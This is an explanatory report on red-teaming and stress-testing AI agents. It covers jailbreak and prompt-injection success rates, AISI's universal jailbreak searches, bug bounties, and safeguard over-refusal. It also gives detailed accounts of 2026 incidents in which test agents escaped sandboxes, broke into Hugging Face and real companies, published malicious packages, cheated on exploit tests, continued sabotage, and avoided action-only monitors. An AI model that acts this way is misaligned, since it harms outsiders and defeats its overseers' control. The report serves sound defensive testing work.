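OpenAI reports large improvements. Attacks that disguise an instruction as the model's own earlier reasoning succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and concluded from over-refusal tests that the model had not simply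 become more reluctant to help.

The average success rate of 0.05 percent can hide an attack that works much more often. Suppose the disguised-reasoning attack still works 8 percent of the time, which is consistent with "less than 10 percent". It would then be 160 times as effective as the average attack, and nine independent attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success.

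The measurement also has a problem, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to supply attacks for Sol's training and to test the result. OpenAI kept the test environments out of training, so Sol could not have memorised the scenarios. But Sol may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style of attack without becoming equally good at resisting other attackers.

Evidence from outside OpenAI gives some support to this concern. In the benchmark results that Schneier reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted indirect injections hardly better than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already been trained against earlier automated attackers, so the comparison shows only what the last round of training added.

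Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve much either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers who adapt over several turns, and the August update was again comparable to recent models. This isn't surprising, since GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, and learning to ignore a stranger's instruction in an email doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse a harmful request from its own user.

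### The universal jailbreak search and AISI's findings

OpenAI used several automated methods and more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, where each task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The model Sol solved 83.6 percent of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0 percent with the jailbreak and blocking switched off, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

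With the safeguards blocking harmful activity, the attacker solved 10.0 percent of the tasks. The safeguards stopped about 88 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. After OpenAI made further changes and ran the same jailbreak again, the attacker solved none of the tasks.

AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing that OpenAI reports, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity, and some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expects further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

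Both results can be true because the 0 percent applies to one known jailbreak, while AISI was looking for new ones. Suppose GPT-5.6 has 50 universal jailbreaks, and a skilled team has a 2 percent chance per hour of finding each one. On average, the team will find its first in about an hour. If OpenAI's repair removes that jailbreak and nine similar ones, the known attack will fail every time, but the team will need only about 15 minutes longer to find one of the remaining 40. OpenAI would have to remove 49 of the original 50 to raise the average to 50 hours.

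The searches also differed. AISI's experts could use their grey-box access to think of new approaches, while much of the more than 700,000 hours of computing may have gone into variations on similar ideas. The safeguards also changed between rounds, so a repair for one jailbreak could leave another open or even create a new weakness.

OpenAI expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. AISI's results test this goal more directly than the fall from 10 percent to zero does, and they are not encouraging. An ordinary attacker without AISI's access would probably need longer to find a universal jailbreak.

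Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. According to Computer Weekly, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across multiple model generations, but every system it tested was vulnerable. Attack methods are also improving, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

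To check whether successive fixes are strengthening its safeguards, a developer should record how long each new search for a jailbreak takes, using teams with similar skills and access. If AISI needed three hours in the first round and 30 in the last, the safeguards would probably be getting stronger even though every round ended in a jailbreak. OpenAI has not published times for the separate rounds.

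### Bug bounties and rapid response

Bug bounties pay outside attackers for what they find. Anthropic has used them repeatedly to test the classifiers that protect its models. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first programme, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail.

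Anthropic also held a public challenge with eight levels. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by the bounty company HackerOne, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams earned a total of $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two needed several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. A bounty at that stage gives the developer time to fix flaws before customers depend on the product.

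Recent searches for jailbreaks have found less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants in a bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only on particular tasks.

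If the chance of success is the same in every hour, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak imply that similar participants would need at least 333 hours on average to find one. AISI often needed only hours against GPT-5.6, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards are stronger, because AISI's experts had much more information about the system than bounty participants usually get, and the two groups may have differed in skill.

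Anthropic also ran automated attacks in which the attacker could back up and retry whenever a safeguard blocked it, for up to 400 turns. The attacks succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says most of these tasks were simple and that it has not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic ones.

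0DIN, a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, keeps its own collection of jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. This suggests that Anthropic's improvements stop many old attacks, including some that the company may never have seen. The 11 that still worked show the limits of a regression suite, which contains only attacks that the developer knows about. They don't contradict the bounty result, since a jailbreak can work without being universal or unlocking anything dangerous. 0DIN has an interest in showing that its collection is valuable, but its testing ended early when Anthropic suspended access to the model, so the true number could be higher.

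People will keep finding jailbreaks after release, so developers need a way to receive reports and fix the weaknesses quickly. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, and OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. A good measure of such a programme is the time from the first report to a tested fix, because other attackers can copy a public jailbreak until then.

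### What stronger safeguards cost legitimate users

The easiest way to stop more attacks is to refuse more requests, but this mostly burdens customers with good reasons to ask. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience legitimate users, who can retry their request on a less capable model. Anthropic's Fable 5 automatically passes sensitive requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to SecurityWeek, early data showed that at least 95 percent of sessions never triggered this switch. Biologists and security specialists probably account for a disproportionate share of the remaining sessions, so the switch affects them much more than the average suggests.

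Safeguards can block legitimate security work. Security teams sometimes need a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates that a vulnerability is real. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4 percent of such tasks with its standard safeguards, but 92 percent with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders. Verified access solves most of the problem for organisations that qualify, but it excludes others and gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts.

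OpenAI has published the same biology measures for several models. The first two rows of the table give the share of requests that each model handled safely, and the last row gives the share of harmless requests that it answered.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.998 |
| Both peaceful and harmful uses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.945 | 0.970 |
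| Harmless | 0.917 | 0.989 | not reported | 0.978 |

The decline from 0.958 to 0.943 means that unsafe responses to severe requests became about a third more common, while over-refusals fell from 8.3 to 1.1 percent of harmless requests. If these rates applied to 100,000 biology requests, ten of them severe, the July model would wrongly refuse about 7,200 fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and give an average of 0.15 more unsafe answers. This would be a good trade unless one unsafe answer did more harm than about 48,000 needless refusals.

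For a biological weapon, it conceivably could. However, OpenAI's monitors could still block the unsafe answer, and the company expects an attacker to need repeated help. The real rates would also differ, because OpenAI chose difficult cases. The decline therefore seems acceptable as long as the monitors work, but it makes the product more dependent on them.

By August, OpenAI had recovered most of the loss, and Astra did much better on severe requests than any of the earlier models. Refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1 percent in the July version of Sol to 2.2 percent in Astra, but stayed well below the GPT-5.5 level. Better training can improve both measures at once, although a developer that concentrates on one may do worse on the other.

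The outside group SecureBio found a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests, from 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.7 percent for Astra with safeguards. Astra also refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better at handling unsafe requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. This may be true on average across the subjects OpenAI tested, but Astra was more likely to refuse harmless requests in both sets of biology results.

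### Did the repairs carry over to GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI extended Astra's adversarial training to jailbreaks, and the reported gains are much larger than for GPT-5.6. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Astra resisted 98.2 percent of the attacks that sought severe biological help, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3 percent. For cybersecurity, Astra resisted 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59.0 percent.

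These comparisons exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra's own scores are more informative, partly because half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This addresses the main weakness in the GPT-Red results for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI combines the two halves in one score, so 91.5 percent could mean 99 percent against the familiar attacker and 84 percent against the unfamiliar one.

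Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers who adapt over several turns. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training, and they differed considerably from the ones used in training. This is better evidence that Astra learned something general, especially since GPT-5.6 had shown no clear improvement against such attackers.

For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI's internal score rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so failures became about 18 times rarer. In Gray Swan's external test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, a roughly threefold reduction. The two ratios aren't directly comparable because the internal score counts single attempts, while the external test counts success within 15. The external test still confirms a substantial improvement, and its 8.5 percent is a better guide than the internal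 score to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The fixes for old jailbreaks appear to have held. OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks against Astra and its safeguards and found no significant loss of protection. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of established attacks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Including the variations makes this stronger evidence than replaying the original attacks alone.

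OpenAI's search for new methods found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added further safeguards in response. The four private organisations that also tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both a gain in prohibited help and a check on how much of its ability the jailbroken model kept. The same organisations had found weaknesses in GPT-5.6, so this result is encouraging, although the criteria for the two campaigns were not identical.

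AISI's rounds were the hardest published test of GPT-5.6's safeguards, and OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards includes no equivalent test. The red-team posts AISI had published by 23 November 2026 don't report a search for jailbreaks in Astra either. There is good evidence that Astra resists the attacks that worked on earlier models, but no independent estimate of how many hours AISI's experts would need to find a new attack.

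## How can a stress test mislead or cause harm?

Even if the supplier repairs the email assistant and it passes every test when they are rerun, the result can be wrong. The test copy may have had fewer connections than the real product, or the model may have already seen the attacks, or recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Overused test sets and wrong verdicts from automated services can add to false reassurance. A test that gives an agent real tools can also harm people who never agreed to take part, as happened several times in the summer of 2026.

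### When the test differs from the product

Small details of a test environment can change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol beat one of AISI's simulated company networks in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed the attack on another, which had antivirus software on every machine and no outdated protocols, although it reached step 21 of 23 three times. According to OpenAI, the two networks are about equally difficult overall. Someone who saw only the first result would probably overestimate the danger to a company with better defences.

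A simple test environment can also make a product look safer than it is. A mailbox with twenty messages and no calendar gives an attacker fewer places to hide an instruction than a real employee's mailbox.

Safeguards and standing instructions can matter even more. The OpenAI test in which agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran without the company's usual protections. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. With ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold.

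A developer that tested only the customer version would therefore learn little about the danger in its own research environment. If it tested only the bare model, it would overestimate the danger to customers. Every configuration in use needs its own test, including those that only the developer's staff use.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Test questions leak when someone publishes them and they end up in a developer's training data. Suppose 600 of the supplier's 1,000 test attacks have leaked. If the assistant resists all of those and 90 percent of the rest, it fails 4 percent of the test, but it would fail against 10 percent of new attacks of the same difficulty. To avoid leaks, one of OpenAI's biology tests uses procedures that scientists wrote up from their own laboratory work. The scientists had to change several steps of any procedure that came from a publication.

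An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test. In the July incident, agents read the paper and public code for ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. OpenAI says most of them cheated to obtain the secret that marks a task as solved. Unlike the version of the test in the GPT-5.6 system card, the July runs had no check that the model had used the intended flaw, so a copied answer could have passed as hacking skill.

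METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem when it measured how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected so much cheating that it did not consider the result robust. The score depends heavily on how the tester treats cheating. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 12 more scores 50 if the tester counts cheating as failure, or 62 if the tester counts it as success.

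### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI looked for this when it tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research by deliberately doing the work badly. In one evaluation, which used ordinary research tasks, AISI found no confirmed sabotage, and the model showed awareness of the test in 3.2 percent of samples. In the other, the model took over work in which sabotage had already begun. It actively continued the sabotage in about 1 percent of runs and showed awareness of the test in 9 percent of samples.

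Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a saved version of GPT-5.5. Sol may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many but mention this less often in the reasoning that evaluators read.

These explanations imply very different sabotage rates when Sol doesn't recognise a test. Suppose Sol never continues sabotage when it does recognise one. If it recognised only the 9 percent of cases in which AISI saw awareness, the overall sabotage rate of 1 percent would imply a rate of 1.1 percent in the remaining cases. If it recognised 90 percent of cases but usually didn't mention it, the rate in the remaining cases would be 10 percent.

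Other evidence makes it hard to conclude from the fall that Sol thinks less about tests. OpenAI measures "metagaming", or reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and found a slightly higher rate in Sol than in GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Metagaming is broader than test awareness, so this doesn't contradict Apollo's result, but it gives no sign that Sol has stopped thinking about tests. However, AISI found that Sol could not yet reliably sustain hidden reasoning without detection, which makes elaborate concealment less likely. A model can still leave a thought out of its written reasoning without trying to hide it.

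Models also misjudge what a test is for. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in roughly 70 percent of samples. A wrong guess can still distort the result, because the model may change its behaviour to suit the purpose it guessed. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations in which a model voices metagaming like evaluations whose questions leaked into training. It found very little metagaming when it replayed real conversations. That is a good reason to include replays in a test programme, although they can't cover every rare attack.

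A model can make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Such mistakes contributed to some of the incidents of 2026.

### Three tests that reached outsiders

The organisations' own reports show that outside connections, instructions and monitoring differed between the tests.

| Test | Connection to the internet | What the agents were supposed to do | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
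| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | No direct access, but a shared service for installing software could reach the internet | Attack the target in their own task, without contacting agents on other tasks | Security alarms, but no monitors reading the agents' reasoning |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Open by mistake | Find a hidden secret, with no stated limits on where to look | No effective real-time check, and discovery only in a later review |
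| AISI's cybersecurity test | Open on purpose | Solve a challenge without acting against outsiders | Containment within about an hour of discovery |

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the shared service as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

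Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

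OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved the monitors for its investigation using what it knew about the incident. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

The tasks themselves contributed, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion. In effect, the test gave very persistent agents tasks that they had no legitimate way to finish.

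Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses breaches at three organisations, the earliest in April. Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a fictional network to find a secret. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

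In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Opus 4.7 broke into the company's system and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. It had considered whether it was on the real internet but decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then realised that the target was real and stopped.

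In AISI's earlier evaluations, Opus 4.7 never actively continued sabotaging research, while Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time. Sabotaging research and attacking a company are different kinds of misconduct, so the results of both tests can be accurate, but Opus 4.7's clean result on sabotage gave little assurance that it wouldn't attack a company.

The breaches occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random check of 500 runs would have had about a 2 percent chance of including any of them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The tester therefore could not rely on occasional checks or complaints from victims to reveal the problem.

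AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten of 122 runs (about 8 percent), the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Besides the attempt to slip harmful code into a public project, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* lists malicious files sent to real people, hidden instructions aimed at AI coding systems, and leftover accounts that later agents could reuse.

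AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That hour doesn't include the time staff took to notice the activity, which lasted from 25 to 28 July. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. It also says it is unsure how far the model understood that the people were real.

### Was the model or the test to blame?

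Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. There is a good case for this view, because the prompt gave the models false information and cybersecurity tests often contain realistic details, so a convincing target did not prove that the models could reach the internet.

By the end of August, Anthropic had become more critical of the models. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The more critical view fits the evidence better, because a false prompt can explain why a model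 attacks a real company by mistake, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising the mistake.

### Realism and containment

The safest test environment has no connection to real systems, but many failures appear only when an agent has working tools. If an email assistant can't send mail, testers can't find out whether it would leak a file. OpenAI gave its agents access to the shared software service because some tasks required them to install programs, and the agents got out of the test environment through that service.

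Realism also makes it harder for a model to notice that containment has failed. Testers add convincing details so that the model will behave naturally, but those details also give it less reason to suspect that a target is real. Telling the model that everything is simulated doesn't solve this, because it makes the test obvious and, if the statement is false, encourages the model to treat real people as part of the simulation.

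Testers can simulate the outside world instead, as AISI did in its later test of GPT-6 Astra, although Astra's outputs often expressed doubt that its surroundings were real. For the email assistant, testers could use a simpler method, a mail server that accepts every message but delivers none. They would see whether the assistant sends salary records to a stranger, but not how the attack would develop if a real person replied.

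Testers also switch off the safeguards that would block a model so that they can measure what it can do, which removes protection just when they are encouraging it to attack. Monitoring can reduce this problem because a monitor that only alerts staff can run without interfering with the model's work. It should cover the model's reasoning as well as its actions. AISI found that monitors limited to actions were much less reliable with GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes appeared to anticipate checks and avoid them.

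### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 31 August, the internal tests were running again, but Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had not said when the external pause would end. The pause protected outsiders but also reduced the outside evidence about new models.

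Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* summarises the new arrangements as sealed environments without internet access, explicit limits on what the agent may attack, checks for escape routes before each run, and monitoring that can block an action or end the run. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no solution inside the permitted area, to see whether a model will go outside it.

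OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and removed the shared software service from the affected research environment. It is putting high-risk code in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw should not be enough for the code to escape. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also training models to report a broken or impossible task or stop safely instead of looking for another way to finish it. In August, OpenAI said many of its research workloads were still paused because they did not yet meet the new security requirements.

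### What a safe test plan specifies

A test plan for an agent should now describe containment in as much detail as it describes the attack. The table applies the lessons to the email assistant.

| Part of the plan | What the supplier writes down | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Test mail goes to a server that delivers nothing. Before each run, someone looks for ways out, including through shared services | OpenAI's agents had an indirect route to the internet, and Anthropic's had an open one |
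| Authorisation | The agent may use only the listed accounts and systems | Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to search |
| Names and data | Employees and companies are fictional, and their names match no real domain | A fictional company shared its name with a real website |
| A safe way to finish | The agent may report that a task is impossible | Unsolved tasks dominated the OpenAI agents' message board |
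| Monitoring | A program checks reasoning and actions during the run, and a named person receives the alarms | OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running |
| Stop rule | Any contact with a real outsider ends the run, and someone outside the test team must approve a restart | OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue |
| Clean-up | The supplier deletes accounts and files that the agent created, and tells anyone affected | AISI's agents left material that later agents could reuse |

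Clear authorisation helps but can't replace containment. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were off limits. But in AISI's test, Astra broke an explicit rule of this kind in about 8 percent of runs.

The stop rule also has to match how quickly harm could occur. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A response within an hour would probably have prevented most of the damage at Hugging Face, which developed over days, but it would have been too slow for the package that Mythos 5 published, which was public for only about an hour. For actions that are hard to undo, such as sending mail, publishing software or making a payment, the plan should require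 prior approval from a separate program or a person. The delay may be a sign to the model that it is being tested, so testers can let harmless actions proceed at normal speed.

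## How often are tests repeated, and who requires it?

The email assistant and the attacks on it will keep changing after each test, so the supplier has to decide when to test again. It can test on a schedule, such as on the first of every month. It can also test after any event that might change the result, such as a new model, tool or data source, a new class of attack, or an incident.

### What the calendar and events miss

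Suppose the supplier changes the assistant twice a week and tests it once a month. A flaw introduced by one of those changes will stay in the product for about 15 days on average before the next test. When the test finds the flaw, engineers must work out which of about nine changes caused it. With a yearly test, the flaw would last six months on average and the engineers would have about 100 changes to search.

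Testing after events avoids this delay, but only for events the supplier notices and takes seriously. The company that provides the underlying model may change it without telling customers, and the supplier may not know about new criminal methods. Someone also has to decide whether a change is big enough to test, and a team that is late with a release has an incentive to call its change minor.

Many small changes can also add up without any of them triggering an alarm. Suppose 1 percent of attacks succeed, and the supplier measures this rate with 2,000 random attacks. Chance alone will typically move the measured rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If each week's changes raise the true rate by 0.05 points, a comparison with the previous week will almost never reveal the increase, but after a year the rate will be 3.6 percent. A comparison with the version from a year earlier would show this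 clearly. The supplier should therefore keep an old version, or at least its scores on an unchanged set of attacks, as a baseline.

### A schedule for the email assistant

The schedule below combines the two approaches. Its sizes and prices are illustrative.

| When | What the supplier runs | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | The regression suite, with 2,000 stored attacks and a set of legitimate requests | About $100 of computing, at five cents a run |
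| A new model, tool or data source | The regression suite, plus an automated attacker on every scenario that the change affects | One or two days |
| Every month | 3,000 new attacks from across the coverage grid, plus the hidden cases | $150 of computing and about two days of reading |
| Every year | Specialists attack each severe scenario, and the supplier reviews its threat model, graders and containment | 160 hours for each scenario |
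| After an incident or a new class of attack | The original attack, reworded versions and other entry points, then the regression suite | Several days, starting at once |

The supplier can adopt a rule that any change giving the assistant something new to read or a new action to take belongs in the second row, which keeps people from arguing that such a change is minor. If the supplier connects the assistant to a payment service, it should also bring forward the yearly specialist test for fraud, because waiting ten months would leave the most dangerous new ability untested.

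The monthly sample has 3,000 attacks because, as explained earlier, that is the minimum for showing a success rate below 0.1 percent.

An earlier example of a release threshold required that no stored attack in the regression suite succeed. If each of the 2,000 attacks still works once in 1,000 attempts, a run will include two successes on average, and about 86 percent of updates will miss the threshold even when nothing has got worse. The supplier should repeat each attack that succeeded a few hundred times on both the old and new versions, rather than rerun the whole suite until it passes.

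### Anthropic's changing rules

When staff test a model more often, they have less time to make each test thorough. Anthropic's first policy on catastrophic risks called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to spend time on frequent evaluations that they could have spent making the evaluations more comprehensive and improving their methods.

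Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required a new round of comprehensive testing if a model's effective compute was four times that of the last comprehensively tested model, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since that model. Effective compute combines computing power with better training methods. A fourfold rise means that the model has improved as much on the relevant tasks as it would have if the developer had trained the older one with four times the computing power. Because the comparison was always with the last comprehensively tested model, two doublings in a row would also trigger a test. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no good way to measure how much fine-tuning improves a model.

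Those triggers applied to capability evaluations. For models that needed stronger safeguards, the policy separately required red teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help. The policy did not specify how many hours the red team should spend, what access it should have or what result would count as a pass. Anthropic had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

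Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has neither the fourfold trigger nor the six-month one. Anthropic instead promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and some internal ones, and describes the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, and how well the safeguards work. When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it publishes an analysis of what has changed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significant extra risk, it has 30 days from then to publish the analysis.

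The new policy gives outsiders regular information about more than one model at a time, but regular reports do not guarantee regular test attacks, because a report can rely partly on tests from months before. Anthropic also decides what counts as "significantly more capable". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 of July 2026, requires a report to describe the situation no more than 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the latest full account could be about seven months old when the next one appears, although the separate analyses of new models would provide some newer information.

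About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were good enough. According to Anthropic's change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026.

The most demanding goal for stress testing is for Anthropic's own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. The company links this goal to a future stage when AI greatly speeds up AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic doesn't treat the goals in its safety roadmap as hard commitments.

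### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI says that its automated red teaming continues while a model is in use. This removes the gaps between test dates, but "continuous" doesn't specify a minimum amount of testing, since a continuous program could try one attack an hour or a million. To judge the testing, a reader would need to know how many scenarios the automated attacker covers each month and how soon it tries newly published methods.

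Company policies often link testing to what a model can do. Every policy in METR's original August 2024 study, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. These thresholds are a good basis for testing a new model but a poor one for retesting an old model, because a new jailbreak can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

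### Independent ratings of company frameworks

Customers and governments often have to judge whether a developer will keep testing from its written safety framework alone. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems.

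Several weaknesses in the developers' commitments affect repeated testing. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red teaming. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so nobody inside those companies has a documented duty to check that the promised tests took place. Many commitments also include phrases such as "as appropriate", so a developer that promises to retest on those terms can skip a year without breaking its commitment.

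Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a developer may test much more or less than it promises. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how often most developers test, though they are good evidence that outsiders can't hold those developers to a schedule. The results also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks more closely at practice. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. In the category for risk assessment, which includes testing, the grades were:

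| Grade | Companies |
|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D+ | Meta |
| D- | xAI |
| F | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral |

OpenAI came first in this category because of its broad evaluations and its range of outside testers. The experts considered dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people, outside testing before release, independent review and bug bounties. A company could do well on most of these with one strong round of tests before each launch, so the grades are little evidence of how often companies retest. The cut-off date also came before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the grades don't reflect it.

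According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels. Repeated tests can still lead to repairs, but a developer that hasn't promised to pause can more easily release a model before a serious problem is fixed.

### Legal requirements in the EU and China

The European Union and China have both written rules about testing, but they ask for different kinds of evidence.

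| Rule | Breadth | Depth | Repetition | Proof of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks | Adversarial testing, with no set amount | No set interval | Duty to reduce risks, with no set retest |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies | More where the developer relies more on its safeguards | At trigger points, after major changes and usually every six months | New assessment before the developer goes ahead |
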